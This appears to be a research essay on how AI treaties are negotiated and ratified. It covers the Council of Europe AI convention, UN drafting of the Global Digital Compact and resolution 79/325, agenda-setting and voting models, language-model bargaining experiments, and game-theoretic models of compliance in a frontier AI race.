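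A signed treaty can go unratified indefinitely if a country's leaders are unwilling to ratify it. China signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1998 and has never ratified it. In Putnam's terms, a Chinese diplomat gains little by blaming the legislature, because nobody would believe it might refuse to ratify.

### How the Council of Europe convention lost its hardest duties

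The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. In 2022 its ministers told a new committee to draft a binding treaty on AI. The EU and eleven non-member states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, also took part, according to Data Phoenix's *The Council of Europe opened a first ever international legally binding*. China, India and Russia did not take part.

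Only member states could vote, but Hoxtell (2025) found from interviews with people involved that the United States and the European Commission dominated the talks (*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*). The Commission was still working on the EU's AI Act and did not want a treaty that contradicted it, so it slowed the talks until EU member states gave it a mandate in November 2022. Serious bargaining began the following spring and ended in March 2024.

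The hardest question was whether the treaty should bind states to regulate private companies. Early drafts covered AI systems run by either public bodies or companies. The American delegation said from the start that it could accept binding rules only for public bodies and companies acting on their behalf. Congress had not settled on its own approach to AI, and President Biden's executive order applied largely to federal agencies. The Americans, supported by Canada, Japan and the UK, asked for an opt-in, under which the treaty would cover companies only if a state chose to include them. The Commission wanted companies covered by default, with a right for states to opt out.

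The Americans largely won the dispute over private companies. Under Article 3 of the final text, published by the Council of Europe (2024), parties must apply the convention to public authorities and to private actors working for them. For all other companies, each party must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the convention's principles to them or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies. This lets a state do much less about private companies than the early drafts required.

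The two sides reversed roles on national security. American officials wanted the convention to cover security uses, so that governments with poor human rights records, such as China's, could not join without accepting limits on those uses. The Commission had no mandate to agree, because EU member states had insisted on keeping security out of the AI Act. The Americans gave way, and parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests. National defence is excluded entirely.

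The convention also exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exemption matters more for frontier AI, because training an advanced model would often fall outside the convention.

Both disputes are consistent with Putnam's claim, but they are weak evidence for it. The side with tighter limits at home won each time, as he would predict, but that side also wanted the weaker rule. Under consensus, the least ambitious party whose participation the others need determines how strong the rule can be, so the spatial model predicts the same results without any bargaining advantage. Conceding on companies was also easier for the Commission because the AI Act already bound those operating in the EU.

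The concession on companies kept the United States in the talks and led it to sign. Hoxtell considers US ratification under President Trump highly unlikely. The other states may therefore have permanently weakened their treaty for a country that never joins. Forecasters should be wary of assuming that a country will ratify a treaty because its negotiators shaped the text.

### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

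Nine states and the EU signed the Council of Europe's AI convention on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. Canada and Japan followed in February 2025, Switzerland in March, and Albania became the latest signatory in June 2026. In late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories but only one ratification, the EU's. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe member states.

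Although the Council of Europe has 46 member states, 27 of them belong to the EU, which signed on their behalf and whose ratification counts only once towards the five required. The EU is not a member state of the Council, so at least three of the four missing ratifications have to come from the 15 member states that have signed for themselves. These include the UK, Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine, Andorra, Liechtenstein and San Marino.

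The Council of Europe's 2001 convention on cybercrime had the same ratification threshold as the AI convention. It took two years and seven months to enter into force, after ratifications by Albania, Croatia, Estonia, Hungary and Lithuania. All but Albania are now in the EU, so forecasters cannot count on them to ratify the AI convention. The AI convention enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait from the fifth ratification. If the last missing ratification arrived in December 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

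The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law". According to the Hungarian business site Portfolio's summary of his argument, the convention has the form of hard law but for now works mainly as a signal. Governments that sign gain a reputation for supporting human rights in AI, and the convention is loose enough that they don't have to change much at home. Jimoh gives two main reasons for the slow ratification. Domestic approval takes work, from legal reviews to new legislation. Some governments also may not want the parties to start meeting, interpreting the convention and monitoring how members apply it, which will happen once it is in force.

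If paperwork is the main obstacle to ratification, governments should ratify eventually, but if they prefer to sign without facing the scrutiny that ratification brings, many may never ratify.

The UK looks more like the second case. British governments can normally ratify a treaty after laying it before Parliament for 21 sitting days, unless either house votes against it, so the procedure itself is a minor obstacle. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a question in the House of Lords on 23 June about when the UK would ratify. The minister replied that the convention was flexible and created no new human rights obligations, but gave no date. North Macedonia, which signed in May 2026, looks more like the first case. It planned to analyse the convention and align national law with it before ratifying, according to Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот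 на Европа за вештачка интелигенција*.

Complying takes real work for small states. Each party must set up or designate an independent oversight body with enough staff and money, and must report within two years on what it has done. The EU could meet most of its obligations through the AI Act, which it already had in place.

A second Council of Europe treaty suggests that governments ratify a treaty faster when they care more about its subject. In December 2025 they began signing a convention to create a claims commission for war damage in Ukraine; the UK signed on 16 December, according to Parallel Parliament's *International Claims Commission* (2026). Nine months later, nine states and the EU had ratified it, as European Pravda's *Нидерланды ратифицировали конвенцию о компенсационной комиссии для Украины* (2026) reports. The AI convention gathered one ratification in two years. The comparison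 is imperfect, since the claims convention creates an institution and requires fewer changes to national law.

### What speeds up or delays ratification

Researchers who study ratification usually follow every country that could join a treaty year by year and estimate how different conditions change its chance of ratifying in a given year. Thomas Bernauer and colleagues (2010) did this for about 250 global environmental treaties and 180 countries between 1950 and 2000. They found that international factors had more influence than domestic ones. Countries were more likely to ratify when they belonged to more international organisations and when other countries had already ratified.

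Gabriele Spilker and Vally Koubi (2016) studied whether treaty design and national approval rules affected ratification of some 200 environmental treaties. Countries were less likely to ratify treaties with harder legal obligations, and less likely to ratify if their own rules required a legislative supermajority. Yoram Haftel and Alexander Thompson (2013) studied the delay between signature and ratification in roughly 2,500 bilateral investment treaties. The delay was longer where the executive faced stronger constraints at home.

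These studies probably understate how much domestic vetoes matter. Negotiators drop proposals that their legislatures would reject, and governments avoid signing treaties they cannot ratify, so many of the worst cases never enter the data. None of the three studies covers security or AI, so for frontier AI they are more useful for the direction of an effect than for its size. A precise treaty with inspections should take longer to ratify than the Council of Europe's loose one, for which ratification is already slow.

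### How many ratifications, and whose

The number of ratifications a treaty needs can greatly change a forecast. Suppose 15 signatories decide independently, and each has the same chance of ratifying within the next two years.

| Chance that each state ratifies | If one more is needed | If four more are needed | If eight more are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79% | 6% | Under 1% |
| 20% | 96% | 35% | Under 1% |
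| 30% | Over 99% | 70% | 5% |

The middle column roughly describes the AI convention, leaving aside its five signatories from outside the Council of Europe. When four more states are needed, raising each one's chance of ratifying from 10% to 30% takes the treaty's entry into force from very unlikely to likely. Small errors about individual governments can therefore cause a large error in the forecast for the treaty.

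In reality, states do not decide independently. Hoxtell expects that some governments may ratify once key states have done so, because they want to take part when the parties decide how the convention will work. The parties must adopt their rules of procedure by consensus within a year of entry into force. When states influence one another, their ratifications tend to come together or not at all, so very early and very late dates are both more likely than the table implies.

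High thresholds protect the first states to ratify from the risk of being bound while most others remain free, but they also cause long waits. The UN's convention against cybercrime needs 40 ratifications and had three in the year after it opened for signature, according to FIRE's *Countries are hiding censorship in 'cybercrime' bills*. The Ukraine claims convention needs 25 and is not in force either, though it would almost certainly have met the AI convention's threshold by now.

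A treaty can also specify which states must ratify it before it takes effect. The 1996 nuclear test ban names 44. More than 170 countries have ratified it, but it has never entered into force because several of the 44 have not, including the United States and China. The Paris climate agreement instead required at least 55 parties that together produced at least 55% of the world's emissions, and it met both thresholds less than a year after it was adopted.

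States could write a similar rule for frontier AI based on computing power. The United States has 75% of the capacity in the UN panel's figures, so it could block entry into force under any threshold above 25%. China, with 15%, could do so only under a threshold above 85%. Under a 55% threshold, the United States would have a veto but China would not. China might still refuse to ratify before the United States did, but its refusal alone could not prevent entry into force.

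### Changing a treaty once it is in force

Rules on frontier AI would need regular updates, and each update can create a new round of vetoes. An amendment to the Council of Europe convention takes effect only after every party has accepted it. If the convention had 20 parties and each independently had a 95% chance of accepting a change, the chance that all 20 would accept it would be 36%. A party can also block an amendment without opposing it, by never making a decision.

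Existing parties can also veto some new members. A country outside the Council of Europe that took no part in the talks, such as China or India, can join only after the convention enters into force, and only if all existing parties agree to invite it. Hoxtell describes the convention as open to any state, but its text sets these conditions.

Some treaties instead use tacit acceptance, under which an amendment takes effect unless enough states object by a deadline. The main treaty on safety at sea adopted this rule in 1974. Under the previous version, two-thirds of the parties had to accept each amendment, and none adopted between 1966 and 1973 gained enough acceptances to enter into force. Most technical amendments now take effect on a date set in advance, unless objections come from more than a third of the parties or from states with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. Under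 the one-third threshold, it would take seven objections to stop a change to a treaty with 20 parties, and a government that did nothing would count as accepting the change.

The International Health Regulations use another version, in which an amendment binds every state except those that object. The United States rejected the latest amendments in July 2025, and they took effect for most other countries that September. This version would be risky for frontier AI because if the country with most of the computing power opted out of a stricter compute threshold, the amendment would miss most of the activity it was meant to cover.

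Tacit acceptance would suit a compute threshold that needs revising every year, provided that negotiators put the number in a technical annex and left the main duties to ordinary ratification. But legislatures have to approve this arrangement when they first ratify the treaty. US senators would be voting on both the current threshold and later ones that the Senate might never review, so those who distrust the arrangement could vote against the whole treaty.

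## How chairs, drafts and packages shape the outcome

Vetoes limit which texts can become law, but they usually leave more than one option. Which one the parties adopt depends partly on who writes the proposal, what it covers and how long the others have to respond.

### The proposer's advantage

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, developed the standard model of this advantage for local budgets in the United States. An official they call the agenda setter, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget that voters can only accept or reject. If voters reject it, spending falls back to a level set by law. The agenda setter wants to spend as much as possible, and so proposes the largest budget that a majority still prefers to the fallback.

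An agenda setter facing a yes-or-no vote generally chooses the proposal closest to its own ideal that enough parties would accept. In the earlier five-party example, the status quo is 10 and the parties' preferred rules range from 20 to 70. The result depends on who proposes and how many must agree.

| Proposer | Ideal point | Result under unanimity | Four votes of five | Three votes of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
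| A | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| B | 35 | 30 | 35 | 35 |
| C | 40 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| D | 60 | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| E | 70 | 30 | 60 | 70 |

Under unanimity, E must accept 30, the most that A will agree to. If three votes are enough, E gets its ideal of 70, because C is barely willing to accept 70 over the status quo. A gets 20 under every rule, since all the others prefer 20 to 10.

Changing the proposer therefore moves the result by at most 10 points under unanimity but by 50 under a simple majority. Who drafts the text matters more to a forecast when the forum votes than when it works by consensus. If any party could propose amendments and a majority decided between them, the result would be 40, C's ideal, because no other point would win a majority against it. Being the only party allowed to make proposals moves the result 30 points in E's favor.

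The agenda setter also gains from a bad fallback. Suppose E needs three votes. E gets 70 if the status quo is 10, 60 if it is 20, and 50 if it is 30. If the status quo is 40, E can change nothing because C is already satisfied. In Romer and Rosenthal's setting, voters whose schools would get no money after a "no" vote can approve a bigger budget than voters with a reasonable fallback.

Romer and Rosenthal suggested testing the model in Oregon, where school districts needed voters' approval for any budget above a legal limit. That limit depended on what each district had spent in 1916, so officials could not manipulate it. In a 1982 follow-up, they found that the model fitted Oregon's budgets better than the rival theory that spending follows the median voter's wishes.

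Treaty talks fit the model less well. Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, acknowledges that the model "puts enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". It assumes a single vote on a single proposal, no counter-offers, and a proposer who knows what everyone wants. Delegates can usually reject a chair's draft and ask for another, so the table shows the most a proposer could get.

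### Why the order of votes matters

The model above covers only one issue. With two or more, majority voting can become unstable, and whoever decides the order of votes gains much more power. The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved this in 1976.

Suppose three states, K, L and M, decide by majority how strict inspections of AI developers should be and how much aid poorer countries should get. Both issues run from 0 to 100. K wants 20 on both, L wants inspections of 80 and aid of 20, and M wants inspections of 50 and aid of 80. Each state prefers whichever package is closer to its ideal, measured in a straight line. The talks start from inspections of 50 and aid of 40, and the chair puts three packages to the vote, one after another.

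| Package (inspections, aid) | Votes in favour | K's distance from its ideal | L's distance | M's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start: 50, 40 | – | 36 | 36 | 40 |
| First vote: 20, 55 | K and M | 35 | 69 | 39 |
| Second vote: 85, 85 | L and M | 92 | 65 | 35 |
| Third vote: 95, 70 | K and L | 90 | 52 | 46 |

Each proposal wins by two votes to one, yet all three states end up further from their ideals than they began. McKelvey showed that unless the voters' ideal points balance exactly, which is rare, every package loses to some other package, and a chair who controls the order of votes can lead the voters from any package to any other.

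The theorem assumes that voters never look ahead, but experienced diplomats do, and they might reject the first package because they can see what the chair is planning. A unanimity rule also prevents the manipulation, because someone loses each of the three votes and would veto the result. For AI, the theorem is therefore most relevant to the UN General Assembly, or to a conference that states hold outside a blocked forum and that decides by vote.

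### What a chair can do

*Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations* (Tallberg, 2006) argues that states let a chair manage the agenda partly because they know unrestricted bargaining can keep returning to the same proposals without agreement. They also do so because negotiators hide what they would accept, since a state that reveals its limit invites the others to push it there. If A insists on no more than 20 and E on at least 40, they may conclude that no deal is possible, even though both would accept 30.

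A chair can help states reach a deal by meeting each delegation in private, learning its real limits and proposing a text that falls within all of them. Tallberg calls this brokerage. It usually rests on states' habit of confiding in the chair and letting the chair write the text, rather than on any formal power. But the chair then knows more than anyone else about which deals are possible, and can choose one that suits the chair's own government.

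Tallberg's article is purely theoretical, and most of his evidence comes from the European Union, where governments took turns chairing the talks. He used two case studies, of negotiations chaired by Germany and by France. France chaired the 2000 talks on the Treaty of Nice and ended up with as many votes in the Council as Germany, which had over 20 million more people. That fits his theory, but France would have fought hard for equal votes even if it had not been chair. Tallberg himself asks how far the findings apply outside the EU, whose members negotiate with each other constantly.

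A chair also needs the delegates' trust. Walker and Biedenkopf (2020), in *Why Do Only Some Chairs Act as Successful Mediators?*, conclude that trust was decisive in the global climate talks, because negotiators let a chair mediate only if they think the chair is competent and fair. At Copenhagen in 2009, a draft by the Danish hosts leaked in the first days. Developing countries complained that a small group had written it without them, and the conference ended by merely "taking note" of an accord. At Cancún a year later, the Mexican chair consulted widely before presenting her own text, and had enough support to overrule Bolivia. Cause and effect are hard to separate in such cases, since delegates may also come to trust a chair because the talks are going well.

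Whoever writes the first draft gains a further advantage. In experiments on price bargaining, Adam Galinsky and Thomas Mussweiler (2001) found that first offers strongly predicted final prices. The participants bargained in pairs over one number, so the effect on a treaty with dozens of articles could be quite different. The drafter does at least choose which subjects the others have to argue about.

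Chairs often ask everyone to work on a single negotiating text instead of competing drafts. At Camp David in 1978, American mediators wrote one text, collected Egyptian and Israeli criticisms, and revised it 23 times in 13 days. Egypt and Israel reached an agreement, though the prospect of American aid also helped.

### Deadlines, scope and packages

Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker (1988) had people bargain over money against a deadline, and a large share of the agreements came in the final seconds. This is good evidence that deadlines affect when people agree, but weaker evidence about whether deadlines affect the chance of agreement or its terms.

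A deadline has more force if missing it has consequences. Guterres asked for an AI framework by November 2027, but there is no penalty for missing that date, so states can let it pass and keep the status quo. The silence procedure, which the General Assembly adopted during the Covid pandemic, gives UN chairs a stronger deadline. The chair circulates a text, which counts as agreed unless a delegation objects before a set time. Negotiators then reopen only the passages to which someone objected, according to the DNS Research Federation (2024).

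Under a silence procedure, a draft is adopted unless a state objects before the deadline. This resembles an agenda setter's yes-or-no offer, except that an objection usually leads to a new draft rather than the end of the talks. States therefore lose little by objecting, so a forecaster should not treat a text under silence as nearly agreed.

A chair can also narrow the subject by leaving the most sensitive uses of AI out of the text. States that would veto limits on those uses then have less reason to object to the rest, but the resulting rule does not cover those uses. Military AI is the main example in the UN talks described below.

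Adding subjects to a negotiation can also make agreement possible. Suppose an inspection scheme would leave one state 6 points better off and another 4 points worse off, while an aid fund would leave the first 3 points worse off and the second 7 points better off. Each state would veto one of the proposals if they came up separately, but the package would leave both 3 points better off.

Some of the best evidence that linking issues helps negotiators reach agreement comes from Paul Poast (2012). He compared successful and failed negotiations over European military alliances between 1860 and 1945, and found that offering a trade deal alongside the alliance substantially raised the chance of agreement. Most earlier evidence came from individual cases, and lists of signed treaties leave out failed negotiations.

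Powerful states can also link issues to put pressure on others. The trade talks that created the World Trade Organization ended in 1994 with a package that members had to accept whole, including patent rules that many developing countries disliked. The United States and the European Community then left the old trade agreement, which made the fallback, in Romer and Rosenthal's terms, worse for countries that refused the package, because they would have lost their guaranteed access to the two largest markets.

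The obvious package for frontier AI combines safety rules with computing power and training for poorer countries, since governments ranked capacity-building first in the run-up to the Global Dialogue. This might win over many members of the G77. It would do little to win over the United States or China, which don't need the aid. A package for those two would have to include something else, such as changes to American limits on chip exports.

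Linking issues can also prevent a deal. Tallberg notes that too many issues overwhelm negotiators, and a state that wants no agreement can add a demand it knows the others will refuse.

### The Global Digital Compact

The UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue went through two rounds of drafting. The first, led by the ambassadors of Sweden and Zambia, produced the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital technology. Many delegations had never dealt with AI governance in depth, according to the United Nations Foundation (2026), a charity that held informal briefings for them. Such inexperience probably increases the influence of whoever writes the draft.

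The first version, United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024), dates from 1 April. It proposed a yearly dialogue and a panel that would report every six months and give early warning when necessary. It also asked for an AI fund with a target of 100 million dollars. It recognised the UN's "central role" in supporting international AI governance. By 11 July the ambassadors had produced a third revision, United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024). They kept the panel and the dialogue, but dropped the six-monthly reports, the early warnings and the fund, and changed the UN's "central role" to "an important role".

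The ambassadors put this version under a silence procedure, giving governments 72 hours to object (Internet Society, *Global Digital Compact Rev.3*, 2024). The objectors included the EU, the G77, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Australia, according to *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found* (2024). The ambassadors had not published the draft, and outsiders learned its contents from a leak.

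A fourth revision went under silence on 27 August, but objections broke the silence after two days. Surasky (2024) names Syria, Iran, Russia, Venezuela, Nicaragua and India as the objectors this time. They objected to many paragraphs, including the one creating the panel and the dialogue. They also wanted the Compact to prohibit unilateral coercive measures in digital cooperation. The UN uses this term for sanctions that countries impose on their own. Surasky thought this demand was more a way to weaken the process than a real concern.

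Six countries still objected, down from most of the UN's membership, and the ambassadors stopped making concessions. On 9 September they sent the General Assembly's president a text in which only the paragraph on internet restrictions had changed in substance, although states had objected to more than twenty paragraphs. Surasky expected the summit later that month to adopt a weak Compact by vote.

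On 22 September 2024, Russia proposed an amendment to the Pact for the Future, the larger agreement to which the Global Digital Compact was attached. The Republic of the Congo moved that the UN General Assembly take no action on the amendment. The motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions, so states never voted on the amendment itself. The Assembly then adopted the whole Pact, including the Compact, without a vote. Two years later in Geneva, where procedural decisions required consensus rather than a majority, Russia could hold up an entire conference with its procedural objections.

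### From the Compact to resolution 79/325

The Compact said little about how the two bodies would work. Maritza Chan Valverde of Costa Rica and Héctor José Gómez Hernández of Spain led the 2025 talks to settle those details. Their first draft, in March, divided the panel into 20 experts appointed by the Secretary-General and 40 advisers elected by the General Assembly, according to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025). Under the final rules, the Secretary-General recommends 40 experts and the Assembly appoints them. The second revision required the panel's reports to be "non-prescriptive", according to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025).

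The talks also changed what states would do before they review the Compact in 2027, and how firmly the text excluded military AI.

| Draft | Next step before the 2027 review | Military AI |
|---|---|---|
| Second revision, 4 June 2025 | None | Mentions that the Compact covers the non-military domain |
| Third revision, 24 June | Prepare a separate Assembly resolution on AI governance | The resolution does not touch military AI |
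| Fourth revision, 17 July | Negotiate a declaration | Excluded from the resolution and from the work of the panel and Dialogue |
| Adopted, 26 August | Hold consultations to agree on "common understandings" | As in July |

The plan for a separate resolution was contentious, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025). In July, Ambassadors Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández replaced it with a declaration. They put that draft under silence procedure on 17 July, with a deadline of 1 p.m. the next day (Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández, 2025). They evidently did not get agreement, because a fifth revision followed on 1 August and the adopted text replaced negotiations with consultations.

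The military clause became stricter too. In the third revision, in United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), it limited only the resolution, while in the July text, published by the United Nations, it also limited what the panel and the Dialogue may do. The change shows that some states cared about this exclusion, but not whether they would have broken consensus without it.

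None of these drafts gave either body binding powers. Even the separate resolution would only have been a recommendation, so states were arguing over whether they would have to negotiate a joint text. The chairs may have left out binding powers because they expected opposition. If so, the drafts understate the influence of vetoes, as ratification studies do.

The final text is resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Under the resolution, the UN must support both bodies from existing resources, and the Assembly can decide during the 2027 review whether they should continue. Mishra and Manger (2025), in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, nevertheless found it unusually detailed for a UN text, with clear mandates and timelines.

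The Assembly adopted it without a vote. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the G77 and China, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

The consensus lasted less than six months. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the United States demanded a recorded vote and called both bodies a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. It lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The 2025 concessions may have kept the United States from forcing a vote that August, but they did not win its support.

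Both bodies survived every draft from April 2024 onwards, but their tasks mostly shrank. The drafts on autonomous weapons weakened in a similar way in November 2026. A reasonable first guess is therefore that a new UN proposal on AI will keep its institutions but that its obligations will get weaker. There are exceptions to this pattern. The third revision in 2025 had the panel update the Assembly up to twice a year instead of once, and introduced the plan for a separate resolution.

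The two co-chairs of the second Dialogue, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, will lead the consultations on common understandings. If they circulate a draft, a forecaster should treat its strongest commitments as close to the most that states will accept. This is a guess, but the consultations will soon test it.

### Bargaining experiments with language models

The agenda-setter model assumes that proposers work out what the others will accept. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, found that AI models often fail to do this. In his main experiment, Qwen3-Next-80B played three representatives, each told to get the best result for its own group. One asked for a plan, another made the only offer, and all three voted. If any of them voted no, every group got its fallback payoff.

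In one game, the fallback was worth 41, 42 and 42 points to the three groups. The second group's representative asked for a plan worth 51, 58 and 60, but the proposer, who represented the first group, offered one worth 77, 33 and 71. The second representative voted no, so everyone got the fallback. A plan worth 57, 47 and 50 would have left every group better off, and it was the best plan for the proposer that the other two would have accepted.

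Ali ran 60 games with two copies of the proposer in each. Both copies saw all the payoffs and a reminder that the offer needed three votes, but only one also saw how many groups would gain from each plan. The copy without this count reached agreements that benefited everyone in 6 games, and the copy with it did so in 31, an increase of 42 percentage points (95% interval 19 to 59).

Even with this help, the proposers did poorly by Romer and Rosenthal's standard. They picked their own best passable plan in 14 of 60 games, compared with 2 without the number. With the number, they made mutually beneficial offers about half the time, roughly as often as if they had chosen at random, since two of the four plans in each game benefited everyone. The voters, however, behaved as the theory assumes. They passed all 37 offers that benefited everyone, and the group that stood to lose vetoed each of the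 other 83.

An earlier study by Ali compared voting rules, using GPT-4.1 in 12 games where the groups' interests conflicted. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 offers passed, and each left one group worse off than the fallback. Only two passed under unanimity, and both benefited everyone. A majority would likewise reach a deal at others' expense in the five-party example if C, D and E imposed a rule of 70 on A and B.

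These results show very little about diplomats. In each study, one model played all three roles, the payoffs were known, and the proposer chose one final offer from a short list. Real delegations can amend a text and have to answer to their governments. They also conceal how much they would gain, so a chair would first have to find out those gains, which Ali displayed on the screen. His experiments give researchers an idea to test on human negotiators, but they don't justify changing a forecast about talks between states.

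## When states gain from joining and complying

Nobody can force a sovereign state to join a treaty, and it is hard to force one to comply. Even if every delegation accepted a treaty on frontier AI and every legislature approved it, the treaty would last only while its members preferred being in it to being outside. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1990s, mostly for environmental treaties.

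### Self-enforcing agreements

No third party can enforce international environmental treaties, so Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) studies agreements that are self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

In the simplest version of the model, ten identical states each decide whether to restrain a harmful activity. A state that does so loses c and gives every state, including itself, a benefit b. Because b is smaller than c, no state will restrain the activity alone. States in a coalition do what is best for the members together. In a coalition of k members, each member that restrains the activity loses c but brings the members kb in total, so they do it only if kb is at least c. The stable coalition is the smallest one that meets this condition.

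Suppose c is 10 and b is 4. Two members would not hold back, because 2 × 4 = 8, which is less than 10. Three would, because 3 × 4 = 12, and each ends up with 12 − 10 = 2. If one of the three left, the other two would stop holding back and the leaver would get nothing, so all three stay. A fourth member would get 16 − 10 = 6, but it would get 12 if it left, because the other three would still hold back. The coalition therefore stops at three, although every state would get 30 if all ten held back.

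Members can punish a state for leaving only by doing less themselves. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements*, which applies the same theory to infectious disease, points out that this also hurts the members who stay. In the example, nine states could threaten to stop if the tenth left, but the tenth would not believe them because the nine would still get 26 each by continuing.

The table shows what happens to the stable coalition when the benefit changes and the cost stays at 10.

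| Benefit to each state (b) | Members of the stable coalition | Each member's gain | Each state's gain if all ten held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 50 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 30 |
| 2.2 | 5 | 1 | 12 |
| 1.1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

All ten states join only when full cooperation is worth almost nothing to them. Barrett's own models were more elaborate, but they led him to the same view, that such treaties improve little on what states would do without them. Later work has relaxed some of his assumptions. *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade* adds trade to a version of the model in which a stable agreement normally has at most three members. Trade can make the agreement much larger, but according to the paper, emissions cuts do not grow in proportion.

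### Depth against participation

The depth of a rule is how much it changes what states would have done anyway. Suppose the ten states can also take a milder measure, such as publishing safety test results. A state that takes it loses 3, but every state, including that one, gains 4. Each state would therefore do this without a treaty. A treaty that required it could have ten members and perfect compliance without changing any state's behaviour.

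George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made this argument about treaties in general in a 1996 article, *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* Other scholars had observed that states usually keep most of their treaty commitments, and concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs and his co-authors replied that states may comply so often because most treaties require little of them. A more demanding rule gives states more to gain by cheating, so it needs a stronger threat of punishment.

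Their argument is hard to test, since nobody can observe what states would have done without a treaty. But it is a good reason not to apply the compliance rate of past treaties to a cap on training compute. The EU will probably comply with the Council of Europe's AI convention, which requires little of it beyond the AI Act, but that would not show whether governments would stop a profitable training run.

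Negotiators still have to choose between depth and participation. Barrett argued in a 2002 paper that a broad but shallow treaty can sometimes achieve more than a narrow but deep one. For frontier AI, which kind would achieve more depends mainly on whether the United States would stay out of the deeper treaty.

After states join a treaty, they also need incentives to remain in it and comply. A survey by Jon Hovi and colleagues, cited in *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club*, distinguishes these from the incentive to ratify a deep commitment. Models of climate treaties often assume that states will comply, because international law obliges them to carry out treaties in good faith. The outcome in *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* depends on this assumption. In its model, two countries each promise to cut emissions in proportion to the other's cuts,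 but if both are free to break that promise, they go back to their original emissions.

### The race for frontier AI

Barrett's main worry was free-riding, which is less of a problem when only a few states matter. The United States and China hold about 90% of the computing power in the UN panel's figures. If the example had only two states and a benefit of 6, both would hold back and gain 2 each. Neither could free-ride by leaving, because the other would then stop holding back too.

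But a leading AI state has a different reason to leave. The first country to build far more capable AI could gain a lasting military and economic advantage. A race could also end in catastrophe for both sides, such as a war or the loss of control over AI systems. Neither government can easily tell whether the other is secretly training a forbidden model.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, put these considerations into one inequality. Their paper belongs to a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, proposed devices on AI chips that would let other countries verify what the chips do or block certain uses. Two states have an agreement, and each decides whether to cheat in secret. Once one of them detects cheating, both race. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each state, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. A state has no reason to cheat if

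V × (1 − p) × w < 1

where V is the value of winning the race, p is the probability that a race ends in catastrophe, and w is the chance that the first state to cheat goes on to win if there is no catastrophe.

In their main example, V is 1.5 and p is 10%, so the agreement is stable as long as w is below 74%. They based the 10% partly on a 2023 survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5% or more. They chose 1.5 as a compromise, since V might be anywhere from 2 to 10 for a state that valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their size, but would be near 1 for a state content with its present position. The table shows how much the result depends on such guesses.

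| Value of winning (V) | Probability of catastrophe (p) | Stable if the cheater's chance of winning (w) is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 3 | 10% | 37% |

If the other side detects cheating at once, w is close to 50%. Verification therefore helps by stopping a cheater from building up a lead, and in the first four rows fast detection would be enough. In the last row it would not, because the prize is worth cheating for even at even odds. At the other extreme, a state would not cheat even if it were certain to win the race, provided p were above 1 − 1/V, which is 33% when V is 1.5. (The paper gives this threshold as 1/V, which does not follow from its own inequality.)

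The same inequality applies to joining in the first place, with w as the state's chance of winning if there is no agreement. Aarne and Petrie say that a leader with an 80% chance might still join under plausible assumptions, but not under the values in their main example, since 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 is 1.08, which is above 1. The leader would join if it put the probability of catastrophe above about 17%, or if the other side offered concessions that made the agreement worth at least 8% more to it. The state that is behind, with a 20% chance of winning, can expect only 0.27 from a race, so it should want an agreement.

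The model assumes that losing to a rival is as bad as a catastrophe, which its authors admit is unrealistic. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit on w in their main example would fall from 74% to 68%. The model also depends on what governments believe. Researchers may think that a race is very dangerous, but their view affects the inequality only if the leaders in Washington and Beijing share it.

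Some designs would have the chips enforce the rules. This makes cheating harder, but if one state found a way around the controls, its rival's chips would still be restricted and the cheater could pull far ahead. An agreement that only verifies compliance avoids this danger, because both sides keep computing power they can use immediately. But if that agreement broke down, a very fast race could start.

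### Forming an agreement and keeping it

Even when the inequality holds, two governments that would both prefer an agreement may still race, because a government that expects its rival to race does worse by holding back alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt.

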